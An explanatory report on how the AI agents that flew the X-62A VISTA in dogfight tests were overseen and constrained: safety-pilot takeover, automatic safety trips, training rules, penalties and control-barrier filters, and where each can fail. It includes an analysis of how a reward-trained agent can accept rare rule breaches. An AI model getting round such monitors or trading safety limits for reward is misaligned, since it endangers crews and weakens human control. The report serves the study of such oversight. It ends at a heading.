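The Have Leash plan did allow some instructions. The test pilot could assign the neural network a position beside the lead aircraft, and either crew member could adjust the network's settings. The crew could also redraw the geofence, a boundary around the permitted airspace, but Hobbs and colleagues assumed that any change would take effect while the safety pilot was flying. This prevents a new boundary from appearing too close to the aircraft while the network is in control, but it requires the safety pilot to take back control to change the boundary.

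As far as public records show, ACE's crews could direct an agent only between test points. A pilot who saw it chasing the wrong aircraft could end the test point and start another. This takes a few minutes in an experiment, but it would not replace the ability to redirect the agent in combat.

### Two ways to disengage an agent

#### The safety pilot's switch

At any point in a flight, the safety pilot could shut off the simulation and the autonomy software, returning the aircraft to normal F-16 controls. Kohler calls this an "independent ability to disengage the AI", meaning that it worked without any action by the agent. This is essential because a faulty program might not respond to a stop command. FlightGlobal mentions that the rear cockpit had automatic throttle tracking, which presumably helped with the handover. If the safety pilot's throttle follows the engine setting, thrust should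 not jump when control changes.

Singletary and colleagues recorded one takeover during their flights in September 2024. A pilot was flying the X-62A towards a geofence and an altitude floor at the same time, and their safety filter had begun to bank the aircraft away. About 140 seconds into the test, a pilot took over from the filter. The recorded g-force then departs sharply from the filter's commands, which confirms that the filter no longer controlled the aircraft. No AI agent was flying, so the episode provides no evidence about ACE's agents.

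ACE has ended, but The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that the X-62A still flies with test pilots who can disengage the agent.

#### Safety trips

The safety trip switches an agent off automatically. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, reports that the system monitors over 200 limits and that engineers proved it in the late 1990s. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controls, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The 2022 upgrade replaced much of the aircraft's computing equipment but left the core of this system unchanged.

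Hobbs and colleagues list examples of what the VSS may monitor:

- the positions of the elevator, ailerons and rudder, and how fast they are moving
- the angle between the aircraft's nose and the oncoming air, both vertically and sideways
- airspeed, roll angle and rate of roll
- g-forces, both vertical and sideways
- limits on the strength of the aircraft's structure.

The limits allow a smaller range of flight than a normal F-16 can manage, so the safety pilot can still recover the aircraft when a trip occurs.

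It matters that the system monitors the aircraft's motion as well as the agent's commands. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, analysed an uncrewed jet, the XQ-58A, before AI agents flew it in July 2023. The jet had limiters that reduced any excessive command to a permitted size. Bowers and Thomas found that the limiters could not prevent dangerous combinations of permitted commands. The limiters also did not account for earlier commands, so an agent could rock the aircraft back and forth in growing swings without sending any command that was too large. A monitor of roll angle or g-force could catch those swings before they became dangerous.

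Gray, the school's chief test pilot, was a safety pilot for ACE. He told The Air Current that when a trip occurs, the pilot has to pause for a moment because "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". He called the experience "disconcerting" but said that the trips protect the aircraft very well.

His account makes it clear that the aircraft still needs time to recover after a trip takes control from the agent, which may have left it in a steep bank or a dive. During that time, the safety pilot has to decide whether the recovery is working. The Air Current's description does not specify the recovery manoeuvre. On the XQ-58A, a comparable system brought roll and pitch to zero and held the current speed before giving control to the remote pilot.

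Cotting said that early tests of the upgraded aircraft checked that the VSS still disengaged properly and that the F-16 controls still worked afterwards. The XQ-58A team had more difficulty testing its automatic cut-off, because the altitude and airspeed limits were fixed and the team had to fly to the real limits to test it. Bowers and Thomas recommended adjustable limits, which would let testers set a false boundary well inside the safe range and check what happens when the aircraft reaches it.

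Safety trips also have a drawback, because each one ends the test point. The VISTA simulation used in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) stopped whenever the simulated aircraft broke a limit, and the researchers had to tune their controller to avoid this. Hobbs and colleagues suggested ending training runs this way too, so that a neural network learns to stay away from the limits before it flies.

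#### How safe did this make the flights?

Gray told The Air Current that every flight test had been "low risk", which in flight testing means no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16. According to Prince's *The AI Test Force*, the school's commandant, Col. James Valpiani, went further and said that the aircraft and the crew acting as safety monitor were "never really at risk". Gray's version is more credible, since ordinary F-16 flying is dangerous and practice dogfights are among the riskier parts of it.

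Sources differ on what the term "safety trips" covers. The War Zone describes them as part of the agents, and includes code to prevent collisions and improper use of weapons. The Air Current describes a much older system outside the agents. The difference affects how much protection the trips give, because a limit inside an agent could fail along with the agent or change when somebody updates it, whereas an external monitor can work even if the agent's software is completely wrong.

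### How much time would a safety pilot have?

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16. Lt. Col. Maryann Karlen, the school's deputy commandant, said that in nose-to-nose engagements the aircraft got "as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour". Neither Karlen nor Kohler, who gives the same figures, says whether this was the speed of each aircraft or their closing speed. Closing speed is more likely, since it would mean each aircraft was flying at about 600 mph. A speed of 1,200 mph is more than one and a half times the speed of sound and far too fast for a normal turning fight.

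On that assumption, the calculation is short. There are 5,280 feet in a mile and 3,600 seconds in an hour, so 1,200 mph is 1,760 feet per second. Two aircraft pointed straight at each other would cover 2,000 feet in 2,000 ÷ 1,760, or about 1.1 seconds. (If each were flying at 1,200 mph, they would have less than 0.6 seconds.)

In laboratory tests, people typically take around a quarter of a second to press a button when they see a light they are expecting. A safety pilot has to notice that the agent is not turning away, decide that this is a mistake and not a tactic, and then act, which could easily take a second or more. The table shows what would remain after three different reaction times. The last column shows how far the aircraft would move aside before the two met, assuming it immediately began a 5 g acceleration at right angles to its path.

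| Reaction time | Distance closed before the pilot acts | Time left | Distance moved aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 440 feet | 0.89 seconds | 63 feet |
| 0.5 seconds | 880 feet | 0.64 seconds | 33 feet |
| 1 second | 1,760 feet | 0.14 seconds | 1.5 feet |

Because an F-16's wings span about 33 feet, even a pilot who reacted in half a second would have almost no room to spare. A real aircraft also takes time to build up to 5 g, which would reduce that room further. A pilot who waited a full second would hit the other aircraft at almost the same point as one who did not react.

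This is a worst case, and it probably overstates the danger of the actual flights. Karlen gave 2,000 feet as the closest the aircraft came. If they passed each other with that much space between them, they were never a second away from a collision. The other F-16 also had a pilot who could turn away. But the calculation shows that a safety pilot cannot wait until two aircraft are 2,000 feet apart to correct an agent's mistake. At two miles, the same closing speed gives 6 seconds, which is enough time to judge and act. The safety pilot therefore has to know in advance where the agent should begin to turn, and take over if it does not turn there.

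Automatic protection matters because a computer can check a limit many times a second and respond without deliberating. However, the examples of VSS limits that Hobbs and colleagues give all concern the X-62A's own condition, not its distance from another aircraft. Trips based on those limits would protect the crew from an agent that overstressed the aircraft or lost control of it, but not from one that stayed within the limits while flying towards the wrong place, even into a collision. In the Have Leash plan, a separate filter handled the distance between aircraft, with the safety pilot as a backup. ACE relied on training rules in its software and on pilots who knew what to expect.

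### How a takeover can go wrong

A switch does not guarantee that a takeover will work. Hobbs and colleagues used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to examine this problem in detail for Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly either the X-62A or a Calspan Learjet into formation with a crewed aircraft. Older methods of safety analysis mostly cover parts that might break, while STPA also covers accidents in which every part works but a person or a machine gives the wrong command, or the right one at the wrong time.

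In the design by Hobbs and colleagues, the safety pilot's stick sends flight commands to a selector all the time, but the selector normally uses the neural network's commands instead. To take over, the pilot sends a separate signal to a monitor, which then switches the selector to the pilot's commands. The same monitor triggers the automatic safety trips, so a fault in it could disable both these trips and the pilot's takeover. Hobbs and colleagues therefore required the monitor to switch to the pilot if it developed a fault, and to alert the pilot to the fault.

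#### Too late

A safety pilot may take over too late because they are distracted or have lost sight of the other aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues propose that the pilot end the test if either lasts too long, even when nothing else seems wrong. This is sensible, since a pilot who cannot see the other aircraft cannot judge whether the neural network is about to steer into it. But the rule depends on the pilot noticing their own distraction, which is difficult, particularly for someone whose main task is to watch a system that usually works.

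#### Too early

A pilot who does not know exactly where the automatic limits are may take over from a neural network that is flying safely. The team then has to repeat the test point, which exposes another crew to the ordinary risks of flight. Hobbs and colleagues asked for a briefing on the limits before every test.

An early takeover also limits what researchers can learn about the agent. If the pilot takes over at two miles during a close pass, researchers can't tell whether the agent would have turned away at one mile. A cautious safety pilot can make an agent look less reliable than it is, or hide a serious fault by stopping the agent before the fault becomes visible.

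#### Not at all

A fault in the connection could stop the pilot's command from reaching the selector, so Hobbs and colleagues suggested two to four separate paths for it. A pilot may also be unable to act properly. A neural network can stay within every limit of the aircraft and still put enough physical stress on the people aboard to impair them. A dogfighting agent is particularly likely to do this because hard turns are a large part of its job. An automatic trip would help only if the aircraft crossed a limit, and it would then hand control to the same impaired pilot.

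#### Confusion over who is flying

The fourth problem arises when the cockpit display shows the wrong controller. If the monitor has switched control to the pilot but the display still shows the neural network flying, the pilot sits back and nobody is flying the aircraft. If the display shows that the pilot has control while the network still has it, the aircraft does not respond when the pilot moves the stick, which could alarm them into calling off the whole flight. A missing status message could cause similar trouble.

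Hobbs and colleagues listed problems that could occur in a test that did not yet exist. They did not estimate how likely these problems were, and their study is not evidence that the X-62A had them. But the fourth problem did occur in a real aircraft, the XQ-58A. Bowers and Thomas analysed that aircraft and found that its remote pilot could see whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the agent was not always in control when the mode was on. The pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. Bowers and Thomas recommended a clear display of the agent's status.

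A safety pilot in the X-62A has an advantage over a remote pilot because they can feel the aircraft move and look out of the window. When Calspan upgraded the cockpit displays in the late 1990s, long before ACE, one aim was to show the safety pilot the status of the experimental systems, according to Bailey and Landers. For ACE, APL says that its communication links gave the pilots and the ground team "clear situational awareness". It does not say how anyone measured this, or what the safety pilot's display showed when an agent took or gave up control.

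## What rules and limits were the agents held to?

The safety pilot's switch and the automatic safety trips could end a dangerous manoeuvre, but a pilot gains little from an agent that constantly needs stopping, so ACE also required its agents to obey rules in flight. This was new for the Air Force. According to Kohler, high risk and a lack of independent control had historically kept machine learning out of aircraft.

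When the Defense Department made the dogfights public in April 2024, it listed the agents' requirements. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes the list, which has two groups:

- safety requirements: flight envelope protection, and avoiding collisions with other aircraft and the ground
- ethical requirements: combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire.

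The department added that the team had worked "in advance of formal verification methods", which are used to prove mathematically that a program always meets its specification. Without such a proof, the evidence that ACE's agents would follow the rules had to come from training and testing.

### The safety requirements

ACE's early simulations left out part of the aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights, g-forces and angles within which it can fly safely. Hefron, the program manager, told reporters that agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but that the simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the team added those rules before the live dogfights. Some of the simulated victories may therefore have relied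 on manoeuvres that would have damaged a real aircraft.

This and Verdict's report that the 2020 agent could make only turns that an F-16 could withstand can both be true, because a cap on g-force does not prevent every overload. An aircraft that rolls sharply during a hard turn puts more load on one wing than the other, and can exceed a structural limit at a g-force that would be safe in a steady turn.

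Collisions are a familiar danger in practice dogfights. Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's commandant, cited dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the last few decades. He said that ACE built on efforts such as the collision avoidance system that F-16s already carry. Singletary and colleagues explain that the version for avoiding the ground predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain and, if it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. A dogfighting agent has a harder task, because it has to fly close to another aircraft without hitting it.

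### The rules for practice combat

ACE officials referred to the training rules for practice combat without naming a document. The standard rules for air-to-air training are in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), issued the month before ACE's agents first flew the X-62A.

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, one contractor's account of its work on ACE, gives two of the program's own limits. The table compares them with those in the manual and the 2020 contest.

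| | Air Force manual | AlphaDogfight Trials | ACE flights, from Shield AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum altitude | 5,000 feet above the ground for unlimited manoeuvring | 1,000 feet | 10,000 feet |
| Minimum separation | 500 feet, or 1,000 feet at night, in bad weather and for some student training | None | 1,000 feet |
| Nearly head-on gun attacks | Stop inside 9,000 feet | Allowed | Not published |

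ACE's limits were stricter than the ordinary ones. Shield AI does not say whether it measured the 10,000-foot floor from the ground or from sea level, but Edwards is only about 2,300 feet above sea level, so the floor there was well above 5,000 feet either way. The 1,000-foot separation matches the distance the manual requires between a crewed aircraft and a remotely piloted one when they are in radio and visual contact. Shield AI does not explain the choice.

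The rule on gun attacks would have banned the head-on shots that won Falco the 2020 contest. The simulated gun in that contest reached only 3,000 feet, so every head-on shot was well inside the rule's 9,000-foot limit.

That rule also gives pilots time to react. At the closing speed estimated earlier, two aircraft 9,000 feet apart would meet in about 5 seconds. At the 1,000-foot separation limit, they would meet in less than 0.6 seconds, which is too little time for a safety pilot to act.

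Other rules make pilots predictable to each other. When two aircraft approach head-on, each normally passes to the right, and the one with its nose higher tries to go above. An attacker who loses sight of the opponent must turn away from its last known position. Practising only against other programs would not lead an agent to adopt these conventions unless its developers added them. The rule about losing sight also depends on pilots knowing they have lost sight. ACE's agents received their opponent's position as data, so the equivalent failure would be a lost or incorrect data feed.

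The manual has two calls for stopping a practice fight. "Terminate" stops manoeuvring with a particular aircraft or in one part of an exercise, for instance when somebody goes below the minimum altitude without creating a danger. "Knock it off" stops all manoeuvring. Pilots use it when a dangerous situation is developing, an aircraft has a serious fault or somebody loses track of what is happening. Everyone then moves to a safe altitude and acknowledges the call. Shield AI describes ACE's altitude and separation limits as "knock-it-off" criteria, so a breach was a reason to stop the fight as well as a mark against the agent.

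### Weapons and the "ethical" requirements

A *weapons engagement zone* can mean the region in which a weapon can hit its target, such as the simple cone ahead of each aircraft in the 2020 contest. Air defence planners also use the term for a block of airspace in which one type of weapon is assigned to deal with threats. The Defense Department did not explain which it meant. Under the first meaning, an agent must not take a shot that cannot hit, while under the second it must not fire outside its assigned airspace, even if the shot is easy.

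A *clear avenue of fire* is a line to the target with nobody else in the way. If an agent is chasing an enemy and its own wingman crosses between them, the agent should hold fire, however well it is aiming. Under a related rule in the manual, attackers may not attack the leading aircraft in a formation from behind unless they can stay clear of those following it. Johns Hopkins APL reports that ACE's developers practised two-against-one fights in simulation, where another aircraft can get in the way. A flight against a single F-16 gives little opportunity to test how an agent handles this.

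These requirements cover only a small part of what people usually mean by the ethics of autonomous weapons. Most training rules prevent accidents between aircraft on the same side. Nothing on the list required an agent to distinguish an enemy from an airliner or to wait for a person's permission to shoot. Neither was needed in these flights, because the team had chosen the opponent in advance and the weapons were simulated. Kendall said that the team had complied with "American norms for safe and ethical use of autonomous technology". The list supports this claim for safe conduct in practice combat, but it provides no evidence about choosing targets in war.

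### Where a rule can act

Developers can deduct points when an agent breaks a rule in training, or reject an agent that breaks the rule too often in simulation tests. During a flight, software can watch for a breach, or change a command before it causes one. The table shows how much evidence there is that ACE used each method.

| Method | Evidence from ACE |
|---|---|
| Penalty in training | Good evidence that the team trained agents to comply, but no published penalty values |
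| Check before flight | Good evidence, from several organisations |
| Monitoring in flight | Partial: ADOM contained the rules, but APL describes monitoring them before flight |
| Filter on commands | None for ACE's agents |

#### Penalties

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that training rewarded the agents for doing the right thing and corrected them when they did the wrong thing. For example, Shield AI says pilots on early flights found its agent too aggressive when closing in for a gun shot, and suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers built this rule into the training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately on later flights.

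The conservative shooter from 2020 showed that a large reward can outweigh a penalty. Even a very large penalty can also have little effect if a breach is unlikely, because the agent learns to weigh the penalty by the chance of a breach. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for a kill and can choose between two turns. A wide turn wins half the time and never breaks the separation rule, so it is worth 5 points on average. A tight turn wins 60% of the time but breaks the rule once in 200 attempts.

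If the penalty for a breach is 100 points, the tight turn is worth 6 − 100/200 = 5.5 points, and training favours it. If the penalty is 1,000 points, the tight turn is worth 1 point, and training favours the wide one. But if the agent then finds a tight turn that breaks the rule only once in 2,000 attempts, that turn is worth 5.5 points again. However large the penalty, training will still favour a risky turn if the chance of a breach is small enough. Raising the penalty further could also teach the agent to avoid fighting.

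The calculation also depends on the agent having learned the risks correctly. The agent may misjudge situations that were rare in training or in which the real aircraft behaves differently from the simulated one.

#### Checks before flight

Each ACE team tested its agent first in software, then with real aircraft hardware connected to the simulation, and only then in the air, according to Search and Shield AI. APL also monitored the safety and training rules in software to find problems before Kendall's 2024 flight. Valpiani said the team moved to live engagements only when the agents were routinely safe in simulation.

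Shield AI's benchmarks before flight included a kill rate above 90% when its agent started with the advantage and a death rate below 10% when it started on the defensive. The company also measured how smoothly the agent flew. It made "near-zero" safety violations a top priority but does not give the rate it accepted.

"Near-zero" could describe very different violation rates, because Shield AI ran millions of simulated dogfights a day. An agent that broke a rule in one fight out of 100,000 would commit about ten violations in a million fights. If it committed none in a million independent fights, the team could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about three in a million. That would be strong evidence, but only about fights like the simulated ones. Shield AI writes that simulation and real flight "do not match one-to-one", and an official from the Air Force Research Laboratory's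 separate autonomy program called live flights critical for checking the difference.

Changing an agent also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. An update may fix one fault and introduce another, so the team needs to check the new version against all the rules, not just the one the old version broke.

#### Monitoring in flight

APL does not describe ADOM warning the crew about a breach in the air, though the safety pilot could watch for one.

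In a statement quoted by The Debrief, Valpiani said the flights produced "no violations of the training rules". This is encouraging, particularly because the agents flew nose-to-nose passes, but he did not say how the team detected violations or whether it counted breaches of ACE's stricter limits. His statement also does not support the claim in FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* that the AI "flew just as safely as a human pilot". Serious F-16 accidents are rare enough that the Air Force counts them per 100,000 flying hours, so a few dozen test flights cannot show whether an agent has more of them than a human pilot.

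If Valpiani's statement covers the flights in which Shield AI described aggressive approaches, the agent worried pilots without breaking any rule, so obeying the rules was not enough to make its flying acceptable to them.

### How a filter changes a command

A filter on commands is a form of *run-time assurance*, in which a separate monitor changes or replaces a controller's commands when they would break a safety limit. A safety trip switches the agent off, but a filter can correct the command and let the agent keep flying. The filter also needs no information about how the agent chose its command, which makes it useful for neural networks.

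One way to build such a filter uses a *control barrier function*. This is a number, h, that measures how far the aircraft is from breaking a limit. It is positive when the aircraft is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter allows only commands that satisfy this condition:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The left side is how fast the safety margin is changing. On the right, the designer chooses the function α, which is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. The aircraft may therefore approach the limit quickly while it is far away, but must approach it more slowly as it gets closer. At the limit, the margin may not shrink.

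Many commands may satisfy the condition. The filter in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* chooses the one nearest to what the controller wanted, by solving this problem:

minimise ‖u − u_desired‖² over u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here u_desired is the original command and u is the command that the filter sends. If the original command is safe, it is also the nearest safe command, so the filter sends it unchanged. An aircraft has several controls, so the designer sets weights that determine, for example, how much a change in roll counts compared with a change in speed.

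#### An example with altitude

Suppose the floor is 10,000 feet and the agent directly controls how fast the aircraft climbs or descends. Then h is the altitude minus 10,000 feet, and dh/dt is the rate of climb. Let α(h) be 0.1 × h per second. The condition then limits the descent rate to one tenth of the remaining margin per second. The table shows what happens when the agent repeatedly commands a descent of 300 feet per second.

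| Altitude (feet) | Margin, h (feet) | Fastest descent allowed (feet per second) | Descent the filter sends (feet per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 300 |
| 12,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 11,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 14,000 feet, the filter allows the agent's command to descend at 300 feet per second. At 12,000 feet, it reduces the descent to 200 feet per second, the fastest rate the condition allows. If the agent keeps commanding 300, the aircraft's margin above the 10,000-foot floor shrinks from 2,000 feet to about 740 feet after 10 seconds and 100 feet after 30 seconds, but never reaches zero. The filter prevents a breach regardless of the reward, whereas an agent trained with a penalty might still breach the limit if the reward were large enough.

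A real aircraft cannot change its rate of descent instantly, so the filter has to act earlier. Suppose the aircraft is at 12,000 feet and descending at 150 feet per second. This is within the allowed 200, but the allowance is shrinking by 15 feet per second every second as the aircraft loses height. The filter applies the same kind of condition to the gap between the two rates, which requires an upward acceleration of at least 10 feet per second per second. With the wings level, that means pulling about 1.3 g while the aircraft is still 2,000 feet above the floor.

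#### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee holds only if the aircraft can do what the filter commands. An aircraft 200 feet above the floor and descending at 600 feet per second would need more than 1,800 feet to stop descending, even with a net upward acceleration of 3 g, so no command could keep it above the floor. The filter has to intervene much earlier. The basic method in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing* does not include limits on the aircraft's controls. Its designers instead tuned the filter until its commands looked reasonable in simulation.

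The choice of barrier function also affects how the filter can move the aircraft. One design in that study could make the aircraft speed up, slow down or pitch to avoid a collision, but could not make it roll, so it might fail to turn away from a boundary. A more complex design could also roll the aircraft. The researchers tested that version in simulation on a model of the X-62A, flown by a neural network trained to hold a given altitude, heading and speed. The network flew the model towards another aircraft, and the filter steered it clear.

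### The Guardrails flights

Between 9 and 20 September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a related filter, Guardrails, on the X-62A, completing 14 test points in five flights. A human pilot, rather than a learned agent, supplied all the commands that the filter supervised and deliberately tried to break the limits.

Guardrails uses a control barrier function but does not solve the optimisation problem above. It mixes the pilot's command with one from a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees, in three steps:

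1. The software predicts the aircraft's path if it started the backup turn now.
2. It finds the smallest safety margin along that path.
3. As that margin shrinks, it gives more weight to the backup turn and less to the pilot.

The mixture is:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The aircraft follows only the pilot's command when λ is 0 and only the backup turn when λ is 1. Suppose the pilot asks for a roll of 40 degrees per second towards a boundary, and the backup turn needs 20 degrees per second away from it. The aircraft rolls towards the boundary at 25 degrees per second if λ is 0.25, and away from it at 14 if λ is 0.9. Blending the commands takes less computation than repeatedly finding the nearest safe command, and the pilot usually keeps some control. The software also accounts for the aircraft's physical limits because it predicts the whole turn.

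| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| G-force between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The command stayed within the limits, but the measured g-force went over by a fraction of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Pushed towards the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed between them but bounced gently near the floor |
| A geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the boundary and stayed outside |
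| Geofence, altitude floor and g-force together | Tried repeatedly to break them during a 10-minute test | The aircraft stayed above the floor and out of the closed airspace, with slight g-force overshoots |

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, but they count tests in which the g-force slightly exceeded its limit as successes. The overshoots happened because the filter capped the commanded g-force, and the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the simple model predicted. A wider margin would probably have prevented them, but the mathematical guarantee would still apply only to the model.

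The bouncing occurred because control shifted rapidly between the pilot and the backup turn as the pilot kept pushing towards the floor. Giving the backup more authority would have reduced this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep meaningful control. The filter also began to intervene well before the aircraft reached the floor, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly.

Limits can also conflict. In one of the combined tests, the filter banked the aircraft to 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle requires 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit. At a slightly steeper angle, the aircraft could not have held its height without exceeding that limit. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which limit matters most.

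These are good results for a first test on a full-sized aircraft, but 14 test points are too few to reveal rare failures, and Singletary runs a company that develops such filters commercially. A pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding test, but an agent might produce rapid sequences of commands that no pilot would try. The filter also did not prevent collisions with other aircraft, which is the protection a dogfighting agent would need most. The team left that for future work.

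Even a better filter could enforce only rules that engineers can express as numbers. Altitude and separation limits are easy to express this way, and the requirement for a clear avenue of fire can be too if the software has the position of every nearby aircraft. The instruction to stop when "a dangerous situation is developing" is much harder to turn into a formula, so it still depends on a person's judgement.

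### HAVE HOLIDAYS

In April 2026, the Test Pilot School returned to the subject in a program called HAVE HOLIDAYS. According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the team installed a third-party autonomous agent on the X-62A and tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits set by their users. The team also added new processing hardware for the aircraft's sensors.

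User-set limits would give people another way to direct an agent. Developers set training penalties months in advance, but a user could choose a different altitude floor or boundary for each mission. If the limits worked with agents from different companies, users would also not have to rely on each developer to train its agent to respect them.

The Air Force has not published results showing how well this worked. Kohler does not list the limits, explain whether the rules changed the agent's commands or switched it off, or report whether the agent ever tried to cross a limit. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) does give figures for HAVE HEAT, a parallel program in which an agent made 27 interceptions in eight flights using live infrared data. Neither account mentions whether users could change a limit while the agent was flying.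 If they had to set it before take-off, they could restrict where the agent went but could not respond to something unexpected during the flight.

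## What happened on the flights of 2022 to 2024?

An AI agent first took control of the X-62A on 9 December 2022, over the Mojave Desert in California. Within 17 months, ACE's agents had gone from fighting computer-generated aircraft to fighting a crewed F-16 while the Secretary of the Air Force rode in the X-62A. DARPA and the Air Force published few figures about these flights, and some of the figures conflict.

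### December 2022: virtual opponents

Two programs shared the aircraft that month. ACE's agents flew dogfights within visual range. The Air Force Research Laboratory's program, Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO), aimed to build an AI autopilot that could also navigate, carry out reconnaissance and fight at long range. Its manager, Terry Wilson, told Breaking Defense that AACO's agents practised basic flying and navigation and fought a virtual enemy beyond visual range.

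In both programs, the agent flew a real aircraft against a simulated opponent. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that ACE's opponents were also AI agents. According to DARPA, each flight included many test points with different starting conditions and opponents. The safety pilot sat in the rear seat, and the person in the front seat chose and loaded the agents.

A virtual opponent removed the worst danger of a dogfight, a collision between the two aircraft, but the agent could still fly into the ground, leave its airspace or overstress the aircraft. The safety pilot also could not see the opponent through the canopy, so they presumably had to judge the agent's tactics from a display.

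Accounts differ on the number of flights. The laboratory counts 12 between 1 and 16 December, while Wilson gave about eight for ACE and six for AACO, or about 14 in total. The laboratory's starting date is probably the planned one, since Breaking Defense reported that the team had scheduled the first flights for 1 December and then delayed them. Cotting, the Test Pilot School's research director, had said that the aircraft could fly twice a day, which would allow exactly 12 flights in the six working days from 9 to 16 December. Wilson may have counted a flight twice if it carried agents from both programs. The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight* gives a total of more than 17 hours, or about 1.4 hours per flight if there were 12.

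Search reports that the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) formed a team in 2022 that trained a "liquid time-constant network", a neural network whose units respond faster or slower depending on their input. The team had this agent flying within six months, whereas training for ACE could take years. DARPA does not list MIT among the developers whose agents flew in December 2022, so MIT's probably flew in 2023.

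### How flight differed from simulation

After the December flights, Hefron, the program manager, acknowledged that they had differed from the simulations but did not say how. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that, at a briefing after the September 2023 dogfights, he listed the remaining gaps between simulation and flight among the program's lessons. Valpiani, the school's commandant, said at the same briefing that the agents had behaved in some unexpected ways, but he gave no examples either.

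The most specific public example is Shield AI's agent, which closed in too aggressively for gun shots until engineers changed its training. Neither DARPA nor Shield AI has published a measurement of the gaps, such as how far the X-62A strayed from the simulator's predicted path, so outsiders cannot tell whether they narrowed between the first flights and the dogfights.

The team used its flight data to improve both the agents and the models of the aircraft, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. It needed to improve both because an agent retrained in an inaccurate simulator may learn the same mistake again. Gray, the chief test pilot, said that until an agent flies, "it's all guesswork" (Copp, *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, 2024).

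### Changing the software between flights

According to Kohler, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. That averages about 4,800 lines per flight. The War Zone reports that the agents were reprogrammed nearly every day.

The number of lines of code changed is a poor measure of how much the agents changed. An agent's learned behaviour depends on the numerical settings of its neural network, and retraining can change all of them without altering a line of code. Many of the changed lines may also have been in other software. Johns Hopkins APL says that for every flight test it coordinated changes to the aircraft's onboard software, control laws and test points, as well as to the agents.

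Valpiani said that the team had loaded new software while the aircraft was waiting to take off. In the air, the crew could switch between versions of the same agent from one fight to the next, which let them compare versions on the same day in similar weather. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the team sometimes uploaded software in flight. As quoted by Defense One, Valpiani described only switching between versions in the air, which needs no upload if the aircraft already carries both.

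### September 2023: a crewed F-16

Defense News lists a second round of flights in April 2023. Officials have said almost nothing about them.

In November 2022, Cotting told Breaking Defense that flying against people in real fighters was "still quite a ways out". In the third round, the X-62A fought human pilots for the first time. For two weeks in September 2023, it flew against their F-16s with an agent controlling its stick, rudder and throttle.

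Breaking Defense's later report mentions one human pilot in the X-62A, probably meaning the safety pilot. Defense News and *U.S. military pits AI against human pilots in first ever dogfight test* (Quach, 2024) both mention two pilots, who monitored the aircraft's systems and switched between AI agents to compare their performance.

Search explains that the agent received its data about the opposing crewed F-16 from the F-16 itself, which was in effect reporting its own position. The human pilot presumably had to rely on eyesight and the F-16's own sensors.

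#### From defence to nose-to-nose passes

Students at the Test Pilot School had a major part in designing the tests, Valpiani told Air & Space Forces Magazine. The fights became more demanding in three steps:

1. In the defensive fights, the F-16 had the advantage and the agent tried to survive.
2. In the offensive fights, the agent attacked.
3. In the "high-aspect" fights, the aircraft flew at each other nose to nose. Pilots measure aspect from the target's tail, so a high-aspect approach is nearly head-on.

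Defense News reports that the defensive flights came first to build confidence in the agents' safety. The order makes sense because when the agent is defending, the human attacker is usually behind it and can back off if it behaves unexpectedly. When the agent is attacking, it decides how fast to close in, and a misjudgement could make it hit the F-16 from behind. In a nose-to-nose pass, either aircraft can turn away, but both have very little time.

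The agents therefore had to show that they could fly predictably near another aircraft before the team let them chase one. Officials did not say how many fights an agent had to complete at each step, or what would have made the team stop.

#### Did the 21 flights include the dogfights?

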